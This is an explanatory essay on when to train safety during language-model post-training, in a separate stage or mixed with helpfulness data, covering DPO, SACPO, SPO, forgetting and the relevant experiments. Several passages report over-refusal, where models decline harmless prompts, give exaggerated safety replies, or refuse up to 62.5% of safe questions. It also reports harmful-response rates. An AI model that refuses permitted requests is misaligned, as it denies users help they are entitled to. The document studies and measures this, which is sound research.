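# Training safety in its own stage or mixing it with helpfulness training

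## Post-training stages and the ways of scheduling safety data

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions and hasn't been trained to decline requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Part of that training aims at helpfulness, such as following instructions, answering accurately, and writing code that runs. Another part aims at safety, which in this field mostly means declining dangerous requests or answering them without giving dangerous help. Each aim needs its own training data, and developers have to decide when to use it. They can give safety its own stage, before or after the helpfulness training, or mix safety examples into the stages that teach helpfulness.

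Many developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, that continues next-word prediction on a smaller, selected body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole pipeline for a model family whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The team used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training, then ran three post-training methods one after another.

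### The training methods in their usual order

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the common order as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some developers depart from this order. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, went through reinforcement learning, then another round of supervised fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning.

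Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and training makes each token of that answer more probable. A safety example pairs a dangerous prompt with a suitable refusal. SFT gives the model no examples of answers to avoid.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better one. In a pair for safety training, the better answer might be a refusal and the worse one a harmful answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, built its training set by sampling several answers to each harmful prompt and keeping a pair when the model had produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer.

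The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that preferred answers score higher. They then train the assistant to write answers that score well without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set a goal that, in shortened notation, is to maximise

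$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set 𝒟 and y is an answer. The model in training is π_θ, with weights θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reward model r_φ, with weights φ, assigns the score. The expectation 𝔼 averages over prompts and the model's own answers to them. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, normally of the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence 𝔻_KL measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over answers that the trained model writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalized.

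This problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a refusal scores one point higher than a harmful answer, the solution multiplies the odds of refusing by e², about 7, when β is 0.5, and by e¹⁰, about 22,000, when β is 0.1.

The formula averages only over prompts in 𝒟, so if a stage contains no dangerous prompts, the KL penalty does not measure drift on them. It then protects earlier refusals only as far as good behaviour on ordinary prompts carries over to dangerous ones.

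Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that the reward becomes β·log(π_θ / π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. They also assumed, following the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term then cancels, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs:

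$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The preferred answer is y_w and the rejected one y_l, the average 𝔼 is now over the set of pairs, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The term h(y) is log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is positive if training has made answer y more probable and negative if it has made it less so. At the start of training both h terms equal 0, so the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, with β at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between the two h terms, so it can fall even when the refusal becomes less probable, as long as the harmful answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change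 the weights most, while pairs with a wide correct margin barely change them.

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. With verifiable rewards, the grader is an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Safety can rarely be checked this way, so developers who include it at this stage tend to use a reward model or another language model as the grader.

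### How researchers measure safety and helpfulness

The harmful-response rate is the share of dangerous prompts that a model answers unsafely, as judged by a human or an automated system. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this rate for each public version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT on the branch that became the ordinary assistant, and 3.9% for the finished assistant. DPO raised the rate after SFT, and reinforcement learning then partly reversed the increase. Every stage changed both the data and the method, so these figures can't establish what caused the changes, but they show that a safety score doesn't necessarily improve with each stage.

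The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. A high rate on dangerous prompts is usually good. The refusal rate and the harmful-response rate do not necessarily add up to 100%, because a model can answer a risky question safely without refusing it.

Refusing a harmless prompt is a fault, called over-refusal or false refusal. *Llama 2* (2023) counted cases where the model turned down a legitimate request because of irrelevant safety concerns, and excluded refusals due to lack of ability. The researchers built a test set of 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The false-refusal rate stayed around 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts but was much higher on this borderline set. Any claim about over-refusal therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose.

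Win rate, a common measure of helpfulness, is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that raters preferred InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ties make win rates harder to interpret. The largest Llama 2 chat model won only 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, but it tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, so it came out slightly ahead.

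Helpfulness and safety need separate scores because they can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer, where the fuller answer is more helpful but the refusal is less harmful. Annotators therefore judged the two qualities separately.

### One dataset, five schedules

Suppose there are 10,000 helpfulness examples and 1,000 safety examples, and each weight update uses a batch of 100. Every schedule below makes 110 updates on the same 11,000 examples.

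| Schedule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safety-last | 100 updates on helpfulness, then 10 on safety |
| Safety-first | 10 updates on safety, then 100 on helpfulness |
| Mixed within one stage | 110 updates on shuffled data, with about 91 helpfulness and 9 safety examples in each batch |
| Mixed into every stage | SFT on 6,000 helpfulness and 600 safety examples, then DPO on the remaining 4,000 and 400 |
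| Alternating updates | 10 helpfulness batches, then 1 safety batch, ten times over |

(For the DPO stage, an example has to be a pair of answers.)

Safety-last and safety-first are sequential, or staged, schedules, in which training on one objective finishes before training on the other begins. The remaining three are forms of joint training. Developers can also train jointly by combining rewards. Dai and colleagues subtracted a harm score from the helpfulness score and adjusted the weight on harm during training according to how harmful the model's answers still were.

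The schedules differ in what counteracts a bad update. The last ten updates of the safety-last run contain no helpfulness examples to correct the model if it starts refusing too much. Whether it does depends on the safety set, particularly on whether the set includes harmless prompts with proper answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* added general instruction data for roughly this reason, because its safety data alone paired short task requests almost only with refusals. The safety-first run has the opposite risk, since a hundred updates in a row contain no dangerous prompts. Mixing makes each update a compromise between the two objectives, and alternation never trains on one objective for more than ten updates in a row.

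A separate safety stage also lets developers choose a different learning rate, stop when the safety scores look right, and measure the KL penalty against a new reference model. In a safety-last run with DPO, that reference is the helpful model, so the penalty discourages drift from helpful behaviour. In a mixed run, the reference is the model from before both helpfulness and safety training.

Interleaving, or replay, means adding some safety examples to a stage that mainly trains something else. In the safety-first run, a developer might hold back 100 of the 1,000 safety examples and scatter them through the helpfulness stage. This is mechanically the same as mixing, but its purpose is to preserve a behaviour the model already has.

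### Two meanings of "sequential"

The word "sequential" causes confusion in this literature because almost all post-training applies one method after another. For example, *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, notes that DPO typically comes after SFT. In the scheduling question, "sequential" means training for one objective after another, either helpfulness and then safety or the reverse.

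Training stages can be divided by method or by objective, and the two divisions are independent. Olmo 3 was trained with different methods in sequence, but with objectives mixed within each stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 10,957 examples from a safety set called CoCoNot in the SFT stage and 2,203 in the DPO stage. A developer could also use SFT throughout and train helpfulness before safety. Training helpfulness by SFT and then safety by DPO changes method and objective at once, so if the resulting model is safer than a mixed one, the cause might be either the schedule or DPO.

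### Forgetting and the Pareto front

Staged training runs into an old problem in machine learning called catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when updates for a new task disturb the internal representations that support them. This can happen even if the new data don't contradict the old behaviour, because nothing in the data rewards keeping it. A model has to change enough to learn the new task but stay fixed enough to retain the old one, which researchers call the tension between stability and plasticity. Hou and colleagues argue that post-training faces the same problem, since each round can erode what earlier rounds established.

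Meta's researchers trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on answers sampled from the second, and noticed that it had become worse at composing rhyming lines. They then put the best answers from all earlier versions back into the training data and reported that this fixed the problem, though they published no figures. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a similar loss on standard language benchmarks, and greatly reduced it by mixing updates on pretraining text into reinforcement learning.

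Forgetting describes a loss over time. To compare finished models, researchers use the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both helpfulness and safety. On a plot, helpfulness runs from left to right, measured as win rate against a fixed rival, and safety runs from bottom to top, measured as the share of dangerous requests that the model handles safely. Suppose model A scores 60% on helpfulness and 85% on safety, model B scores 50% and 95%, and model C scores 48% and 88%. C is off the front because B beats it on both measures. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, and a line through them, sloping down to the right, approximates the front. A model that refuses every request is useless, but it is also on the front, in the top left corner, because no other model is safer.

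If a team changes its schedule and its model moves from A to B, the team may have gained nothing, because adding more safety data under the old schedule might have produced the same shift. For a convincing comparison, the team would vary the amount of safety data under each schedule and check whether one whole curve lies further up and to the right. Few teams can afford that many training runs.

### Early history, 2022 to 2023

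In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) quantified the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. The Anthropic team collected preferences for each separately, then trained on both together. They also trained a series of reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, raising the share of harmlessness data from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models.

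The assistants themselves had more problems. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, since a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well on hostile prompts. They partly fixed the problem by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts, while still training on both kinds of data together. By December 2022, Anthropic's researchers had also tried training in stages. In *Constitutional AI*, they started with a purely helpful model and then trained it to be harmless, an early safety-last design.

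Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, combined the two approaches. Its developers put safety demonstrations into the general SFT data, then trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and used both during RLHF. They used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score whenever a prompt was tagged as risky or the answer scored below a safety threshold. They also added a safety-specific step, in which the model answered hostile prompts under an instruction to be responsible and then learned to give those answers without the instruction.

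Meta also ran an experiment that people still cite in favour of mixing. Holding about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed, it trained six models with between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the share of safety data increased, safety scores rose steeply, average helpfulness stayed level, and false refusals became more common. These results call for some caution because Meta scored the models with its own reward models. Meta also mixed the data in the same way for all six models, so the experiment measured the effect of the amount of safety data and did not compare mixing with staged training.

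## The case for training helpfulness and safety in separate stages

In an ideal case, the second stage of staged training gives up exactly as much of the first objective as joint training would. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* for SACPO, a method that trains a model for one objective and then trains the resulting model for the other. The proof addresses the obvious objection to staged training, which is that the second stage can undo the first.

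### Helpfulness with a safety floor

SACPO treats safety as a requirement and helpfulness as the thing to maximise. Write r(x, y) for the helpfulness score of answer y to prompt x, and g(x, y) for its safety score, with higher meaning safer. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[g(x,y)]\ge b$$

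The part before the constraint is the usual objective of RLHF and DPO. The constraint requires the average safety score to be at least b. Because the constraint applies only to the average, a model can meet it and still give a few very unsafe answers.

The textbook way to handle such a constraint is to put a price on safety, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The term λ(𝔼[g] − b) joins the goal, so a higher λ makes safety count for more. At one particular price, the model that maximises this combined goal also solves the original problem. The proof requires that some model clears the floor with room to spare, which is a mild condition, since a model that refuses anything risky would do. The product λb is the same for every model and drops out, which leaves

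$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is joint training on a combined reward.

### Why two stages can reach the same model

The exact solution has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with r + λg as the score:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

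where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), so the last factor splits in two:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Apart from rescaling, the reference probability times the first exponential is the exact solution for helpfulness alone. Call that model π_r. Substituting it gives Theorem 1 of Wachi and colleagues:

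$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Y(x)}\,\pi_{r}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

with Y(x) as the new rescaling factor. The joint optimum is the helpfulness-trained model, reweighted by safety.

The last line is also the exact solution to the simpler problem of maximising the safety score alone while penalising drift from π_r with a coefficient of β/λ. A developer who has finished helpfulness training can therefore reach the joint optimum with an ordinary safety stage. With DPO, the developer uses the helpfulness-trained model as the reference model and replaces β with β/λ.

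The order of the stages doesn't matter because multiplication gives the same result in either order. A developer who trained safety first would run the safety stage with coefficient β/λ, then the helpfulness stage with coefficient β and the safety-trained model as reference. The same two factors would still multiply π_ref. Each objective keeps its own coefficient in either order, which matters for interpreting the experiments below. The argument also extends to more than two objectives, such as separate scores for toxicity and political bias, with one factor and one stage for each.

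### A worked example

Suppose β and λ are both 1, and a model can respond to a risky question in three ways.

| | Comply | Refuse | Safe partial help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Helpfulness score r | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety score g | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| After a helpfulness stage | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| After helpfulness, then safety | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| After a safety stage | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
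| After safety, then helpfulness | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| After joint training | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The helpfulness stage multiplies the three reference probabilities by e², 1 and e, which gives 3.69, 0.20 and 0.82. Dividing by their sum, 4.71, gives the fourth row. The safety stage then multiplies those probabilities by e⁻³, e and e and divides by the new sum. Joint training adds the scores first, to get −1, 1 and 2, then multiplies and rescales only once.

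The two halfway models finish at the same point, although one complies 78% of the time and the other refuses 39% of the time and almost never complies.

The safety stage does reduce helpfulness in the helpfulness-first run, where the average helpfulness score falls from 1.74 to 0.88. The theorem guarantees only that joint training would have ended at the same 0.88, not that a model will keep everything it learned in the first stage.

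### What the proof needs

The proof depends on this form of the KL penalty, known as reverse KL, because it makes the exact solution an exponential. Wachi and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't hold for versions of DPO that use other measures of drift.

The second stage also has to use the right reference model and the right coefficient. If the safety stage in the example penalised drift from the original model instead of the helpfulness-trained one, its exact solution would be 0.02, 0.39 and 0.59, the same as safety training alone, so the helpfulness stage would have no effect on the result. With the right reference but a coefficient of 2 instead of 1, the final model would still comply 33% of the time.

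Exact optimisation is much harder to achieve, because the formula assumes a model that can take on any set of probabilities, and a network with a fixed number of weights can't. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example of a model with a single adjustable number. It chooses between three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, starting from equal probabilities. Raising the number makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If most of the training pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the number to favour the first, which makes the second, the best answer, less likely. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited data that perfectly fit DPO's assumptions about raters.

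If the first stage misses its target in this way, the second stage starts from the wrong point, and the two orders can then produce different models. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about constrained training in general, that methods which don't keep updating the penalty on safety violations miss the optimum when they search over a model's weights. They prove that their own iterative method can find the best constrained model, but only to within a gap that depends on what the network can represent. Theorists who drop the assumption of exact optimisation have also reached the opposite conclusion, that staging falls short of joint training.

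The theorem also doesn't cover how a real safety stage affects answers to ordinary prompts outside its training data. It applies to each prompt separately. If every answer to a harmless question is equally safe, the safety factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so a perfect safety stage would leave the model's behaviour on that question unchanged. In a real safety stage, though, the KL penalty measures drift only on that stage's own prompts, and Wachi and colleagues allow the helpfulness and safety datasets to contain different prompts.

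Wachi and colleagues did work out how much imperfect data can hurt, on the assumption that both scores are linear functions of the same features. They bound the lost helpfulness and the shortfall in safety, and both bounds grow exponentially with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\Big(\text{error in } r+\lambda\times\text{error in } g+B\times\text{error in } \lambda\Big)$$

where B is a cap on the size of the scores. These are worst cases, so real training may do far better. They do suggest being careful with a small β, because cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the same error in the helpfulness score count ten times as much in the exponent.

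### The SACPO experiments

Wachi and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter SFT model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. They trained it on data from PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains more than 30,000 pairs of answers. Annotators ranked each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each training stage made three passes over the data and took about an hour on eight GPUs.

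They tried four variants. Two used DPO for both stages, one starting with helpfulness and the other with safety. The other two started with helpfulness and used DPO for one stage and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) for the other. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the starting model, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 hostile "red-team" prompts for harmlessness. The researchers kept the two sets separate because some safety-trained models had received higher helpfulness ratings in early tests than the researchers thought they deserved. The table shows some of the win rates. The coefficients column lists the helpfulness value first, regardless of which stage ran first.

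| Training | KL coefficients | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Safe RLHF, first version | – | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only (DPO) | 0.1, – | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only (DPO) | –, 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety (DPO) | 0.1, 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness, then safety (DPO) | 0.1, 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness, then safety (DPO) | 0.1, 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
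| Helpfulness, then safety (DPO) | 0.1, 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Helpfulness (KTO), then safety (DPO) | 0.1, 0.025 | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| Helpfulness (DPO), then safety (KTO) | 0.1, 0.025 | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Safety, then helpfulness (DPO) | 0.1, 0.01 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Safety, then helpfulness (DPO) | 0.01, 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

The safety coefficient controlled the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, much as the theory predicts. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 in the helpfulness-first DPO runs recovered about ten points of helpfulness but lowered harmlessness by about 22 points. The best settings beat Safe RLHF, the joint method of Dai and colleagues, on both measures.

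That result is weaker evidence for staging than it looks, because the two methods differ in algorithm as well as schedule. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning, while SACPO uses DPO or KTO. DPO safety training with no helpfulness stage also beat Safe RLHF on both measures, though by only a point on helpfulness. Some of SACPO's advantage may therefore come from DPO. Wachi and colleagues didn't include a joint DPO run on the same data, which would have helped separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of staging.

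KTO worked well for the helpfulness stage but failed for the safety stage. With a coefficient of 0.025, KTO safety training cut the model's helpfulness win rate from 79.2% to 47.9% and left harmlessness unchanged. The other three coefficients did little better on harmlessness. In theory, the choice of algorithm shouldn't matter if each one reaches its exact optimum. The researchers guessed that KTO is unsuited to safety training and left the reasons to later work.

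Wachi and colleagues report broadly comparable results whether helpfulness or safety is trained first, except for a noticeable gap when the second-stage coefficient was 0.01. In that case, the helpfulness-first model scored 62.7% and 79.3%, and the safety-first model scored 42.8% and 69.6%. But the first stages used different coefficients, 0.1 for helpfulness-first and 0.01 for safety-first, so the theorem doesn't predict that these two models should match.

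The safety-first run with a second-stage coefficient of 0.1 should match the helpfulness-first model, because it has the same coefficient for each objective. It scored 67.2% on helpfulness and 80.7% on harmlessness, 4.5 and 1.4 points higher than the helpfulness-first model. With only 129 prompts, a win rate in this range has a standard error of about four points, so these differences could easily be chance. The result fits the theorem, but this is the only matched pair in the experiment, and the comparison was too small to detect a modest effect of training order.

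The model that scored 42.8% still doesn't fit the theory. Its helpfulness stage used a weaker penalty than the matched model's, so it should have been more helpful, but it was less helpful than the model it started from. Its harmlessness score also had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three rounds of judging, while no other model's exceeded 1.5. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the network couldn't represent the optimum or that DPO failed to find it. A very weak penalty may be enough to cause such a failure whichever stage comes first, but they didn't do a helpfulness-first run with both coefficients at 0.01, which would have tested this.

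The researchers repeated the helpfulness-first recipe on two other models. With Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the first stage made the model considerably less harmless, and the second raised harmlessness above its starting level but slightly reduced helpfulness. With Pythia-6.9B and PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety stage improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. The recipe therefore works on models other than Alpaca, but all three models have about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers say its value for much larger ones is an open question.

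None of these runs enforced the safety floor. Finding the right coefficient λ would mean measuring safety repeatedly during training, which Wachi and colleagues considered too noisy and slow, so they tried several values and compared the finished models (a variant of the method averages the weights of two models instead). DPO couldn't have checked the floor either, since it learns which of two answers is safer, not whether either is safe enough. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) find a related fault in the harm scores that Safe RLHF learns from comparisons. When both answers are harmless, training still pushes the slightly worse one towards "unsafe", and five answers to a prompt supply ten comparisons but only five labels of individual answers to correct the scores.

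### Practical reasons to stage

Even if the theorem held perfectly, it would only show that staging is no worse than joint training. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reach the same kind of optimum in a single stage. They subtract a fixed penalty from the helpfulness score of any answer labelled unsafe, which amounts to SACPO's combined reward with a yes-or-no safety score, and they derive losses that train on it directly. They consider multi-stage procedures an ad hoc way to reach that optimum. If both methods produce the same model, any reason to train in stages has to be practical.

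I think the strongest of these is about data.

Nguyen and colleagues' method requires a helpfulness ranking and a safety label for both answers in every pair. SACPO can take helpfulness data from one source and safety data from another, with different prompts and even different formats, such as ranked pairs for one and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for the other. Teams often collect the two kinds of data separately, so with SACPO they don't have to label every pair for both. The stages can also use different algorithms, though in the KTO experiments swapping the algorithm worked well in one stage and ruined the other.

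Staging also lets developers test the model between stages. In the Llama 2 run, a test after the first stage would have shown that helpfulness training had made the model less safe, before any safety training hid the decline. If the second stage goes wrong, the team can retry it from the model saved after the first. Reusing that saved model also makes it faster to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety. To try four safety coefficients, a team needs one helpfulness run and four safety runs, which would take about five hours at SACPO's pace, compared with eight hours for four joint runs of two hours each.

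Finally, a team can apply a safety stage to a model that someone else has already trained. Many developers start from a released open-weight assistant and have no access to its training data, so they can't mix safety examples into its earlier stages. The theorem is less useful here, because nobody can be sure that the released model is the exact optimum for any particular helpfulness score. But the team can still sensibly aim to gain as much safety as possible for a given amount of drift from the released model.

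### Protecting the first objective during the second stage

SACPO's second stage protects the first objective only through the KL penalty, which discourages all drift from the first-stage model equally. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add a term aimed at the first objective itself. Their method, SPO, begins with ordinary DPO on the first objective, which turns the starting model π₀ into π₁. The second stage maximises the second reward, R₂, with a limit on drift from π₁ and a floor under the first reward, R₁. The exact solution is

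$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where α sets how much the first objective still counts.

SPO needs no separate reward model for R₁. As in DPO, the reward is β·log(π₁/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the two saved models supply it. The loss for the second stage becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\varphi_2-\alpha\,\varphi_1\,]\big)\Big]$$

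For each pair in the second dataset, φ₂ measures how far the current stage has shifted the log-odds towards the preferred answer, and φ₁ measures how far the first stage shifted them. When α is 0, the method is plain DPO.

In some pairs from a safety stage, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is helpful but harmful. Helpfulness training probably moved the model towards the harmful answer, which makes φ₁ negative. The term −αφ₁ is then positive, so the loss is lower, as if the model had already partly learned the pair, and the update is smaller. When the safer answer is also the more helpful one, φ₁ is positive and the update is larger. If the first stage had multiplied the odds of the harmful answer by 20 and α were 0.1, the second stage's target shift in the odds towards refusal would be about 1.35 times smaller than plain DPO's.

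With exact optimisation, this term would only increase the weight SPO gives the first objective from 1 to 1 + α, as substituting the solution for π₁ shows. A developer could get the same result by training a little harder in the first stage. In the three-answer example, an α of 0.1 raises the probability of complying from 6.2% to 7.0%.

The measured effect was far larger. Lou and colleagues trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, with α at 0.1, and compared SPO with plain staged DPO. In one experiment, they added refusals to the data to increase the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained for helpfulness first. In the other, they used the original data and trained for harmlessness first. The table gives SPO's win rates over plain staged DPO, judged by GPT-4 on two test sets for each quality.

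| Model and order | Helpfulness sets | Harmlessness sets |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, helpfulness first, added refusals | 81.5%, 78.0% | 41.9%, 40.5% |
| 13B, helpfulness first, added refusals | 81.5%, 81.5% | 57.5%, 54.3% |
| 7B, harmlessness first, original data | 53.1%, 56.3% | 76.9%, 76.2% |

SPO always gained most on the objective trained first, where plain staged DPO would get worse through forgetting. On the smaller model with added refusals, the trade-off was lower harmlessness.

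The difference was clearest in over-refusal. The researchers extended the safety stage of the 7B model to five passes over the data with added refusals, and after each pass they asked it 200 safe questions. The plain DPO model refused between 30.5% and 62.5% of them, while the SPO model refused none after any pass. Because the training data were designed to provoke refusals, these rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary safety stage would cause over-refusal.

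SPO also beat a mixed DPO model on every test set at both sizes, with win rates from 55.4% to 87.3%. However, the mixed model was at a serious disadvantage because of how Lou and colleagues merged the two rankings into one. They put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, and when both answers were harmless, they picked the winner at random. This discarded the helpfulness ranking in the pairs where it could have been used safely, so the result is weak evidence against mixing in general.

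Lou and colleagues ran a more artificial test that bears directly on the theorem. They trained models in four stages, each rewarding a different special token in the answer. The four goals didn't conflict, since one answer could contain all four tokens, and in each stage the other three were equally likely to appear in the preferred and rejected answers. Plain staged DPO should therefore have kept the earlier tokens if it had been optimised exactly. In practice, the final model's answers contained the last token 99.7% of the time and the first three 10.7%, 1.3% and 0% of the time. With SPO, each token appeared in at least 64.7% of answers, and half of the answers contained all four.

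Not every staged run loses this much. On HelpSteer2, a real dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, SPO beat plain staged DPO in only 55% to 58% of comparisons on the first three qualities and 49.4% on verbosity. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) also reset the reference model at each stage, as SACPO requires, and found that the effect on the earlier objective ranged from partial loss to improvement.

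## The case for training both objectives together

Advocates of joint training argue that small losses of safety can build up uncorrected during a long stage that trains on helpfulness alone. In a joint run, the next safety batch is only a few updates away.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) make this argument for two training methods, DPO and SFT, in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. They argue that a staged run moves back and forth between the optimum for one loss and the optimum for the other, and never settles at a point that suits both. They illustrate this with a toy model that has two adjustable weights, one preference pair and one SFT example. Some settings of the weights suit both losses. A staged run missed them and finished far from the ideal trade-off, while two joint methods moved toward them fairly directly.

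### A proof that staging can fall short

To compare schedules, Fernando and colleagues combine the two losses into one:

$$f_w(\theta)=w\,f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-w)\,f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The SFT loss is the average of −log π_θ(y | x) over the target answers, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the DPO loss counts in the combined loss f_w. A model's gap is its f_w minus the lowest f_w that any setting of the model's parameters can reach. For any w strictly between 0 and 1, a model with no gap is on the Pareto front of the two losses.

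Their Theorem 3.3 concerns a run of T DPO updates followed by T SFT updates. For some pair of DPO and SFT datasets, at any w strictly between 0 and 1, the expected gap stays above a positive constant for every sufficiently large T, so longer training doesn't close it. The theorem doesn't establish that this happens on all datasets, or on typical ones.

The proof uses a model with a single adjustable number θ, one preference pair, and one SFT example with a different prompt. The losses work out as

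$$f_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\big(1+e^{5+\theta/2}\big),\qquad f_{\mathrm{SFT}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

Lowering θ always improves the DPO loss, and raising it always improves the SFT loss. Starting from 0, a long DPO stage pushes θ below −10. An equally long SFT stage then pushes it back to 0 or higher.

| θ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
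| −10 (during the DPO stage) | 0.69 | 5.01 | 2.85 |
| −5 (best equal-weight compromise) | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
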